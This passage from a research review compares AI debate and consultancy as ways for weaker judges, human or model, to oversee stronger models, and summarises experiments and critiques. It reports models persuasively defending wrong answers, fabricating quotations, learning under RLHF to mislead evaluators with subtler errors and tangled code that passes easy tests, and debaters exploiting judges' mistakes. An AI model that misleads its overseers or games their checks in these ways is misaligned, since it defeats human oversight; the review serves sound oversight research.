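Khan and colleagues collected 519 human judgements in a small test of two weaker advisers, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with best-of-16. Both were less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo as consultants, and people were less accurate judging debates between copies of either one. The debate result fits the trend for debate, although the questions were different. They draw no conclusion from this test about accuracy in consultancy, so the best human evidence that it declines is still the comparison between GPT-4 and the New York debaters.

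The two weaker models also had very similar results with human judges, even though their Elo ratings were 139 points apart. Human and model judges evidently aren't persuaded by all the same things, so a rating based on model judges is only a rough guide to how well an adviser will persuade people.

### Why optimisation hurt consultancy

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that RLHF had left the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so optimisation had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers, partly by finding deceptive approaches. GPT-4's low $f$ in New York supports this, as does the models' tendency to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer, which Khan and colleagues had to rewrite their prompts to reduce.

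Another, simpler explanation is that judges already accepted nearly all the right answers. A consultant's win rate, $w$, is the average of $t$ and $f$. If it is 80%, even a judge who accepts every right answer must accept 60% of the wrong ones, so no judge can be more than 70% accurate. In general, once the win rate passes 50%, accuracy can't exceed $1.5 - w$. If the consultant always wins, the judge is exactly 50% accurate. Debate has no such limit, because two copies of the same debater split the wins equally however good they are.

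A small replication suggests that model judges were near this limit from the start. Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* used the original experiment's code with GPT-4 Turbo in every role, no selection among arguments, and 40 questions for each set-up. The judge accepted 97.5% of the right answers that consultants argued for and 67.5% of the wrong ones. The consultants' win rate was therefore 82.5%, which limits the judge's accuracy to at most 67.5%, and its actual accuracy was 65%. Because the judge already accepted nearly every right answer, any further gain in persuasiveness had to come almost entirely from wrong ones. In debate, the same judge was right 82.5% of the time.

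This means that optimisation may not favour falsehood as such, although the decline in consultancy is real and judges do accept more wrong answers. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, notes that correct consultants remained much more convincing than incorrect ones even after optimisation, and expects their advantage to grow when measured in odds. Suppose that optimisation raises $t$ from 95% to 98% and $f$ from 40% to 60%. The gap falls from 55 points to 38, yet the odds of acceptance become 2.6 times as high for right answers (from 19 to 1 to 49 to 1) and only 2.25 times as high for wrong ones. The smaller gap is what matters to someone who relies on the judge's verdicts, but the odds are more useful for predicting which answer an adviser would defend if given the choice.

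In the toy model of selection, debate could get worse if wrong rationales vary more in plausibility than right ones. Khan and colleagues found that their scoring model did give more varied ratings to arguments for wrong answers, but debate still improved. They suggest that much of the variety came from poor arguments, which best-of-N discards. However, picking the best of 16 or 32 arguments is fairly mild optimisation, and training a model to win debates could uncover strong wrong arguments that are too rare to appear in so small a sample.

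### Quotations, rounds and votes

Much of the judges' accuracy came from the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in sessions where the advisers could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The advisers' own arguments evidently helped whoever was defending the wrong answer.

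Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more genuine ones, and they made up quotations less often. Part of the improvement in debate may therefore come from better use of evidence, which would matter less where advisers have no text to quote. Although quotations were marked as verified or unverified, the model judge believed both kinds equally readily with the researchers' early prompts, and they had to tell it explicitly to be strict. Of the 16 human judges who completed a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

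Khan and colleagues found that extending debates to as many as six rounds didn't make model judges more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell after the second round. In consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds. Consultants became less persuasive as the sessions went on, whether they defended right or wrong answers, but the drop must have been larger for wrong answers. The researchers suspect that a model judge becomes less deferential as it asks more questions. This is one of the few results in which consultancy improves without a second adviser, but they tested it only with model judges.

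Majority voting also helped in debate but not in consultancy. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same debate several times and the majority decided, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, which removed 19% of the errors. Three votes were enough to get this gain. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one reading to the next, but if a consultant's argument fools the judge on most readings, it makes the mistake more consistent.

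Pooling human judges' verdicts improved accuracy in both debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues combined several people's verdicts on each question and gave more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each person had seen a separately generated transcript, and in consultancy some people had been randomly assigned a consultant with the right answer and others a consultant with the wrong one. Pooling the consultancy verdicts was therefore closer to hearing both sides than to asking several people about the same consultant. The improvement doesn't show that a panel would be any better than an individual at catching one persuasive wrong explanation.

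### Is random assignment a fair test?

Outside these experiments, nobody normally tells a model to defend a wrong answer half the time. Roger mainly argues that researchers should instead compare debate with open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend and training rewards it for being convincing. If right answers are easier to defend, the adviser should learn to choose them, even if truth is not one of its goals.

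Open consultancy could also work well with an unreliable judge. Suppose right answers are only slightly more convincing on average, and judges react so erratically that they pick the right side in barely more than half of debates. An adviser that can't predict those reactions still does best by defending the right answer every time, so its choice of answer could be far more reliable than any single verdict.

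The argument fails on questions where the wrong answer is easier to defend. An adviser trying to win would choose the wrong answer every time, and the judge would do worse than chance. A commenter on Roger's essay doubted that right answers usually have the advantage when nobody argues against the wrong ones. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and that a judge would need to compare the two to choose between them.

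One of the researchers behind the debate experiments also replied, defending random assignment as a way to measure what judges learn. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything, so the score doesn't show whether the conversation helped. With random assignment, the same judge would score about 50%, which makes it easier to see how much a judge learns from each set-up. He agreed that nobody should use consultancy this way to answer real questions.

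Random assignment may also make judges more sceptical than they would be in practice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that random assignment leaves out the effect of knowing a model is usually right. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They read GPT-4's answers and then researched the questions online. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Half the participants also got guidance from GPT-4 on what to look up, but this gave them no overall advantage.

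In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered hard questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw its arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was no better than accepting the model's answer every time.

Hidden-text consultancy probably overstates how often a judge will face a wrong answer, but it could understate how readily the judge will accept one. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments similarly accepted far more errors from an adviser they knew had been right before.

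### Debate without a hidden text

A hidden story is a favourable setting for debate because the evidence needed to refute a lie is usually somewhere in the text, an honest debater can quote it, and the judge can understand it immediately. Here the judge lacks access to information, but a judge who checks the work of a much more capable model may also lack the skill to follow the argument and may have no agreed text to check it against. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent an alternative story in which the wrong answer is correct.

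Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note that the first experiments with short debates on QuALITY did not make judges more accurate, even though debaters could quote a text. Their own experiments had 507 human participants and used Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than GPT-4 Turbo, as the adviser. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and there was no hidden text. The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

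| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with judges voting in groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with debate and group voting were statistically significant, and the small fall with consultancy was not. Debate's lead over consultancy is less secure than these results make it look, because judges in the debate condition began ten points lower and so had more room to improve. They finished nine points ahead. Still, people did learn something from debates between copies of a strong recent model, even though the debaters had no text to quote from.

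They learned much less than Khan and colleagues' judges, who reached 88% accuracy. This suggests that the high accuracy in the QuALITY experiments depends heavily on verified evidence, although the questions and judges were too different to attribute the whole shortfall to the missing text.

The consultancy result is harder to interpret. At 49% accuracy, the judges' verdicts contained essentially no information about which answer was right. Claude Opus 4.5 may have persuaded the judges of right and wrong answers equally well, or the judges may have ignored it and kept their original beliefs, which were right about half the time. The overall accuracy doesn't distinguish a very high $f$ from a very unpersuasive consultant.

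*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found a similar pattern when people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many had firm beliefs. Accuracy rose by 6.9% after debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy. So the advantage of debate extends beyond fiction that judges know nothing about, although it seems to be smaller elsewhere.

Neither experiment varied the strength of the adviser, so whether human judges become more accurate as debaters improve remains largely untested outside QuALITY. Results with model judges are less encouraging. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some model judges and hurt others, and Elasky and Nakasako found that debate on programming tasks could greatly increase the share of wrong answers that a model judge accepts.

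Researchers have also begun to train debaters instead of just selecting their best arguments, which puts much more pressure on the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Arnesen and others (2024) made judges more accurate by training a model to debate against itself. Wells and others (2026) used reinforcement learning with a weaker model as the judge. This improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

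## Weaker models as judges of stronger models

Models are cheaper and faster judges than people. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million model calls, which let them vary the task, the adviser and the judge far more than they could have with people.

A small model can also be a less able judge, not just a less informed one. It may fail to follow a correct proof even when given all of it, which is closer to the position of a person checking work beyond their ability.

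Researchers who use weak models in place of human judges make the strong assumption that these models make similar mistakes to people judging questions beyond their expertise. In Khan and colleagues' study, human and model judges both did better with debate than with consultancy, but they differed on how persuasive they found particular advisers. Results from model judges are of some practical interest even if the assumption is false, because developers also use models instead of people to rate answers during training.

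### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The judges answered 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the adviser could read a text that the judge couldn't, as in the QuALITY experiments. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the adviser and judge had the same information, so the adviser's only advantage was its ability. The last set included images that both could see.

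When Kenton and colleagues assigned the answers to argue for, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three kinds of task. But the researchers regard consultancy as a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a harder test.

Debate helped every judge except Gemma, the weakest, on tasks where the judge could not see the text the debaters were arguing about. Judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. When judges and debaters had the same information, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain, and Gemma and the strongest judge did better without debate. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments could add little.

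### When the adviser chooses its answer

To study open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues kept only the sessions in which the consultant had to defend the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of same-information questions and 71% of questions with images. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong ($t \approx f$), so their approval carried almost no information about which answers were wrong.

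In open debate, a second model argued against the adviser's choice. Judges then accepted slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. This doesn't necessarily improve overall accuracy, because right answers are much more common. If the adviser is right 84% of the time, lowering $t$ by one point loses 0.84 correct verdicts per 100 questions, while lowering $f$ by one point gains only 0.16. Debate therefore improves accuracy only if $f$ falls by more than five points for every point that $t$ falls. For the weaker judges, $f$ didn't fall that much, and they were more accurate with open consultancy.

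These results correct an error in the first version of the paper, where the code accidentally used the weak judge's own answer to decide which side the consultant would have chosen. This made open consultancy look worse than it was. The researchers found the bug after a reader pointed out that weak judges would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant. With the bug fixed, weak judges were about as accurate as the consultant, as one would expect if they mostly agreed with it.

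Judges also accepted wrong answers more often when the consultant would have chosen them itself than when they were assigned at random. There was little difference for right answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average, which is the selection problem again. Alternatively, models may argue better for wrong answers they would have picked anyway, as the human persuaders did in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Under either explanation, experiments that assign wrong answers at random will understate how often judges accept errors that models make on their own.

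### Do stronger debaters help the judge?

Kenton and colleagues then had five debaters of different strengths compete in one-round debates and gave them Elo ratings. Every debater was more persuasive when it defended the right answer. Judges were somewhat more accurate with stronger debaters, but the gain was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY. It came mostly from the hidden-text tasks, where the judge depends on the debaters for evidence. On the same-information tasks, neither the ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much between debaters. Choosing the best of four arguments made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive without making its judges significantly more accurate.

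A small replication on school mathematics problems, using seven debaters, four judges and 100 wrong answers with worked solutions, found that more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Two of the four judges, both from the Llama family, rated GPT-4o lowest, although it was one of the strongest models in the test. The GPT-3.5 judge rated the GPT-3.5 debater highest, and the smaller Llama 2 judge rated the larger Llama 2 debater highest. If judges favour arguments that resemble their own writing, a high rating may have little to do with skill, which would help explain why ratings didn't predict accuracy.

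In both experiments, the researchers only prompted models to debate or selected among their arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained models to debate, which made model judges more accurate on reading comprehension questions. Training models to persuade as lone consultants did not improve judges' accuracy. This supports Khan and colleagues' result for debate under stronger optimisation, but the debaters again had a text to draw on.

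### Current models on code, logic and mathematics

The models in these experiments are now old. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested much newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge. The tasks were programming contest problems, competition mathematics and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

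The adviser wrote its own solution, so the wrong answers were genuine mistakes. In consultancy, the adviser then defended the solution over two rounds. In debate, a critic (another copy of the adviser's model) also read the solution and could agree or disagree with it. The two acceptance rates below are calculated from the error counts in the accompanying preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which covers code and logic.

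| Adviser and judge | Task | Consultancy: $t$ | Consultancy: $f$ | With a critic: $t$ | With a critic: $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 99% | 49% | 100% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 96% | 70% | 99% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 95% | 61% | 95% | 33% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 93% | 42% | 95% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 84% | 38% | 88% | 43% |

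For the first three pairs, the critic cut $f$ by 23 to 28 points without worsening $t$. It made no significant difference for the other two. The logic figures come from fewer than 50 wrong answers each, so they are less precise than the figures for code.

In the Opus pair, a judge that saw only the solution accepted 65% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After Opus 4.6 had defended the same solutions unopposed, the judge accepted 96% and 70%. The discrimination gap was about 25 points in both cases, so the explanations made all the answers more believable without helping the judge tell right from wrong. Adding the critic doubled the gap to 52 points.

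The Opus 4.5 judge tended strongly to agree with the consultant, but Elasky and colleagues overstate this when they say, in a reply to a comment, that it always agreed. By their own counts, it rejected about 30% of the wrong answers. Not every judge showed this tendency, since the larger Qwen judge accepted 65% of wrong solutions without hearing the adviser defend them and 61% after hearing the defense.

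In the two Qwen pairs, judges accepted 61% of the larger adviser's wrong programs and 38% of the smaller one's, even though the larger adviser faced a more capable judge. This comparison can't isolate persuasive skill, because the larger adviser made fewer errors, probably on harder problems, and the smaller adviser's 4B judge was also stricter with right answers.

### A dispute about the score

Elasky and colleagues reported their results mainly as macro-F1. For right answers, the F1 score is

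$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of right answers accepted, $FP$ the number of wrong answers accepted and $FN$ the number of right answers rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for rejecting wrong answers. The researchers chose it because most of the advisers' answers were right, so plain accuracy would flatter a judge who accepts everything.

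Julian Michael, who had led the New York debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 could favour debate even if debate didn't help judges tell right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts 50% of answers at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random has about 0.40. Judges accept answers more often in consultancy than in debate, so their score could be lower in consultancy for that reason alone.

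Elasky and colleagues accepted that this could happen and checked whether it had. With the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge accepted 79% of answers in debate and 86% in consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the real difference was 14 points. They also recalculated the results with Youden's index, the discrimination gap. Debate increased the gap significantly for five of eight combinations of models and task, by 26 to 29 points for the first three pairs in the table and by 12 or 13 for two pairs in mathematics. Their reply is convincing on this point, though the gains in plain accuracy were smaller, between 2.5 and 11 points.

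Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, and that the set-up is more like a grader with extra help than a debate. Elasky and colleagues agree that the set-up isn't adversarial. Their results therefore can't show what would happen if one model had to attack every answer, right or wrong, or if both sides were trained to win.

The mathematics results also look different beside a judge who sees only the solution. These are macro-F1 scores:

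| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges scored lower once the adviser had defended its solution. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts from the less capable models and found much more false agreement in consultancy than in the other set-ups. Some of the drop may reflect the problem that Michael raised, because a judge who accepts more answers, both right and wrong, loses points on this score. Only the strongest of the three judges scored higher with the critic than with the solution alone. For gpt-oss 20B, most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from the drop in its score under consultancy.

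### Judges who check and judges who summarise

Two programming problems from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* show why it matters whether the judge checks a critic's claims.

In one case, the program had to build a tree with a given total size. The adviser's program accepted some totals that no tree could have. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge retraced the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that the lower limit was wrong, the judge worked out the true limit, tried a case that neither model had mentioned, and found the error.

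In the other, the program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic said so. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for zero, although no such rule existed. The judge concluded with 99% confidence that the critic was mistaken.

The researchers had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own before a correct verdict. The three judges that benefited from a critic checked for themselves in 78% to 100% of cases in both set-ups. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate, and the smallest Qwen judge did so 67% and 53% of the time. When a second opinion was available, these two judges tended to summarise what the two models had said. No person verified Opus's labels, but the fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be explained by borderline cases.

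Even the better judges, whose scores came within three points of the critic's own, may have relied on the critic more than these figures suggest. In Elasky and colleagues' later analysis, the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how often it reached the right verdict, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would account for some of the drop. But the researchers think the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. If so, the gain came from having a good critic, and a persuasive critic with bad intentions could hurt the judge's performance as much as this one helped it.

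The critic matters less as the judge improves. When the 122B Qwen model replaced the 35B model as judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate. Rewording the judge's instructions also narrowed the gap between the two set-ups, from 14 points to 7 for the 35B judge. A simpler prompt helped that judge in consultancy but made the gpt-oss judge worse. Some of what looks like a fixed weakness in a judge therefore depends on the prompt.

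Later speeches rarely changed the judge's verdict. Among the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the critic's first message. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. These models didn't seem to use the extra rounds to narrow their disagreement, although the theory of debate expects them to.

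An earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako had suggested the opposite. Their judge accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate, but 30% after seeing only the program. The preprint attributes this mainly to a faulty test set, in which an automated review found problems with 57% of the 1,140 tasks. For example, one task was to list the dates in a range, including the first and last days. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only a list of nine, so a judge who approved a correct program was counted as fooled. The result is therefore no longer good evidence that debate makes judges easier to mislead.

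The preprint cites Engels and others (2025), who had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. For a given difference in strength, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the other model grew stronger.

### Persuasion between models

Other researchers have measured how well one model persuades another, without regard to right or wrong answers. Their experiments might show whether larger models are more persuasive and whether larger judges are harder to persuade, but the results depend heavily on the set-up.

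In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had nine models play fictional characters with different backgrounds. One character argued about a propaganda statement, and another rated its belief in the statement before and after the argument. Roy measured the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two sets of beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more.

The size of the change depended far more on the listener than on the persuader. Mistral Nemo, the most persuasive model, produced an average change of about 0.15, only 26% more than the least persuasive model. The average change per listener ranged from about 0.04 to 0.25. Mistral Nemo was also one of the easiest models to persuade.

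Roy then compared four models from the Qwen 1.5 family, ranging from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. The 7B model changed its beliefs most and the 14B model hardly at all. Larger persuaders were no better than small ones at persuading the smallest model, and were sometimes worse. Roy suggests that a medium-sized model may understand an argument well enough to be affected by it but not well enough to resist it, though this is a guess because the comparison included only one model of each size.

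The 14B model's resistance is also hard to interpret, because Roy's measure records how far beliefs moved, regardless of the direction or whether the claim was true. A listener whose beliefs never change can't be misled, but a good argument can't correct it either. A judge needs to tell true claims from false ones, and the evidence on that is more straightforward. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, more capable models were generally better judges, and upgrading the Qwen judge made it more accurate in consultancy.

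*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models, from the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. The tests ranged from changing a listener's opinion on a social issue to persuading the listener to donate. GPT-4.1 mini played the listener in every test that needed one.

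Seven models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of that agreement came from small models usually ranking near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero, so which of them looks most persuasive depends largely on the test.

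General ability correlated strongly (0.90) with success in persuading the listener of an opinion. When models argued for false facts, the correlation was −0.57, so more capable models tended to do worse. In the false-facts test, each model received 120 factual questions with false answers and wrote misleading evidence for each answer in eleven styles. The listener read one paragraph at a time and then answered the question.

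The more capable models did worse because they often declined to support the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused or corrected it in 84%. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the order changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

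A model's willingness to mislead, as well as its ability, has a large effect on the totals. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a false answer in about a third of all its attempts, assuming its corrections never misled the listener. A less convincing model that declined only 12% of the time, the lowest rate in the test, and otherwise succeeded at the median rate would have caused a false answer in 55%.

The 91% is the most relevant figure for whether capability makes wrong explanations more persuasive, because it is close to a false positive rate for an assigned wrong answer. It suggests that capability does make them more persuasive, at least when the judge is a small model. But the models chose which claims to support, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have supported mainly those that GPT-4.1 mini was likely to accept anyway. A fair comparison would use only the claims that every model supported.

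Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they varied. Roy varied the listener and found that this mattered most, while Dementaviciute and colleagues kept the listener the same in nearly all their tests, so differences between persuaders stood out more. Roy's models also covered a much narrower range of ability. Comparing models with 1.8 and 14 billion parameters reveals little about how either would compare with a leading model of 2026.

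### Which results might hold for people

The effect of a one-sided defence is the result most likely to hold for human judges, because Steyvers and colleagues found a similar effect in people who read longer explanations. The likely cause also applies to people as well as models. A defence gives the reader reasons to accept an answer but rarely suggests where to look for a mistake, so a reader who can't check the answer independently has little else to judge it by.

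A critic who supplies a short, specific test should help people too. Anyone who can run a program can see what it does with an input of zero, and would not have invented a rule that wasn't in the code. But people may not run the test, since a hurried judge facing two confident models may also prefer to summarise their arguments.

Other results probably depend on the quirks of model judges. Kenton and colleagues looked at 12 logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the debater with the right answer had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. Judges also tended to favour an answer for its position, first or second, and did so more in debate than in other set-ups. Letting them write out their reasoning before the verdict usually made no difference or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models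 are trained to answer questions directly and that judging a debate is unfamiliar to them.

Debate helped model judges little or not at all on the same-information tasks, but it may help people more, since people benefited from debate more reliably than model judges did in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Results from model judges could also overstate how much debate helps people, because a model judge reads every word of a long technical argument that a person with only three minutes would not finish.

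Rankings of persuaders are the least likely to carry over to human judges, because they change with the test and with the judge's model family. They also differed between the human and model judges in Khan and colleagues' study. Any particular size at which a model becomes easy or hard to persuade is just as unlikely to carry over, since people have no equivalent of a parameter count.

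## Models trained on human approval

In most of the experiments so far, a model defended a wrong answer because researchers told it to. Hackenburg and colleagues optimised models for persuasion, but they rewarded changes of opinion directly. RLHF rewards responses that people approve of, so a model could become better at defending its own mistakes without anyone asking it to persuade.

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong explanations more persuasive. They found a large effect, but other researchers have since found serious problems with the training that produced it.

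### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models. They first trained the reading model, a version of Llama 2, to imitate answers and arguments from the New York debates. They first trained the programming model, a version of DeepSeek-Coder, on correct solutions to APPS, a set of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They then applied reinforcement learning to both models and compared each one before and after this step.

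The reading model went through two separate reinforcement learning runs, which began from the same starting point but used different reward models. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in Khan and colleagues' study. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' responses.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness had a correlation of 0.49 with evaluators' verdicts.

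Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading model's answers. They had the passage but only three minutes. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. During a trial stage, the researchers dismissed 20 other recruits, including some who blindly agreed with the model.

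| Task and reward | $f$ before | $f$ after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from Khan and colleagues' data | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy hardly changed.

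Wen and colleagues calculated $f$ only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained model making its errors on harder questions. Evaluators of the reading model judged the same wrong answers from both versions, and only the arguments differed. The restriction is less effective for programming, because two wrong programs for the same problem can fail in quite different ways. The first two rows of the table start at different values of $f$ for the same initial model because each comparison has its own set of shared errors.

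The last two columns show that evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more trusting. Because the reading model was right about half the time, the discrimination gap is roughly 1 minus twice the share of wrong verdicts. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the gap fell from about 18 points to 4. With the other reward, it fell from about 14 points to −17, which is worse than chance. RLHF's effect here seems worse than that of longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study, which made right and wrong answers more believable by similar amounts.

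Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain statistically ($p = 0.049$), since it comes from only ten people. The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so less effort doesn't explain the mistakes either.

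### How the wrong answers changed

The reading model fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes defended one answer for several sentences and then switched to the other. After RLHF, it argued consistently for one answer, its fabricated quotations supported that answer, and its reasoning errors were subtler. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked the quotations. More evaluators were completely certain that a wrong answer was right after RLHF than before.

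The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first. In one case, the evaluator approved a program from the trained model that passed 27% of the full set of APPS tests and rejected one from the untrained model that passed 58%. The untrained model had put the faulty step in a short, separate function where it was easy to see. The trained model had written a long, tangled series of loops and conditions, so the evaluator relied on tests instead of reading the code, and the program passed them all.

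Evaluators also tended to look first for code that would crash in unusual cases, such as a reference to an item before the start of a list. The trained model wrote fewer such lines, but it could have learned to do this without learning anything about evaluators, since a program that crashes is also less likely to pass the two easiest tests.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every APPS test. On a subset of 160 questions, accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and $f$ increased much less than with the flawed rewards. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, because its reward didn't depend on them, and evaluators often chose "unsure". For programs, evaluators became more confident and their confidence became more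 accurate. The large rise in $f$ therefore came from what the original rewards measured, not from reinforcement learning in general.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such probes work almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears. The probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. A plausible reason is that this model had no internal signal marking a program as bad. It may just have learned to write programs that pass easy tests.

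### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to build on this experiment, and they question its results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But they argue that Wen and colleagues' code gave the reading model almost no way to earn its reward except by misleading people, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary RLHF.

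The first problem is that neither reward model received the passage during the reading model's training, only the question, the two options and the reading model's answer with its argument. The reward model built from Khan and colleagues' data had not received passages during its own training either. Neither could check an argument against the passage, so they could reward only how convincing it sounded.

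The second problem is that the reading model was given only a small part of each passage. The code cut each one to fewer than 500 tokens, although the average passage has about 5,000. Llama 2 can't read an entire average passage, but it could have read over eight times as much as it was given. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

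A model in this position can do little more than guess and argue well for its guess. When the critics reran the original code, the reading model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases. Guessing like this gives an accuracy of about 50%, which matches the original result. The missing passages would also explain the fabricated quotations, since the model had few real ones to use and the reward model couldn't distinguish real quotations from fake ones.

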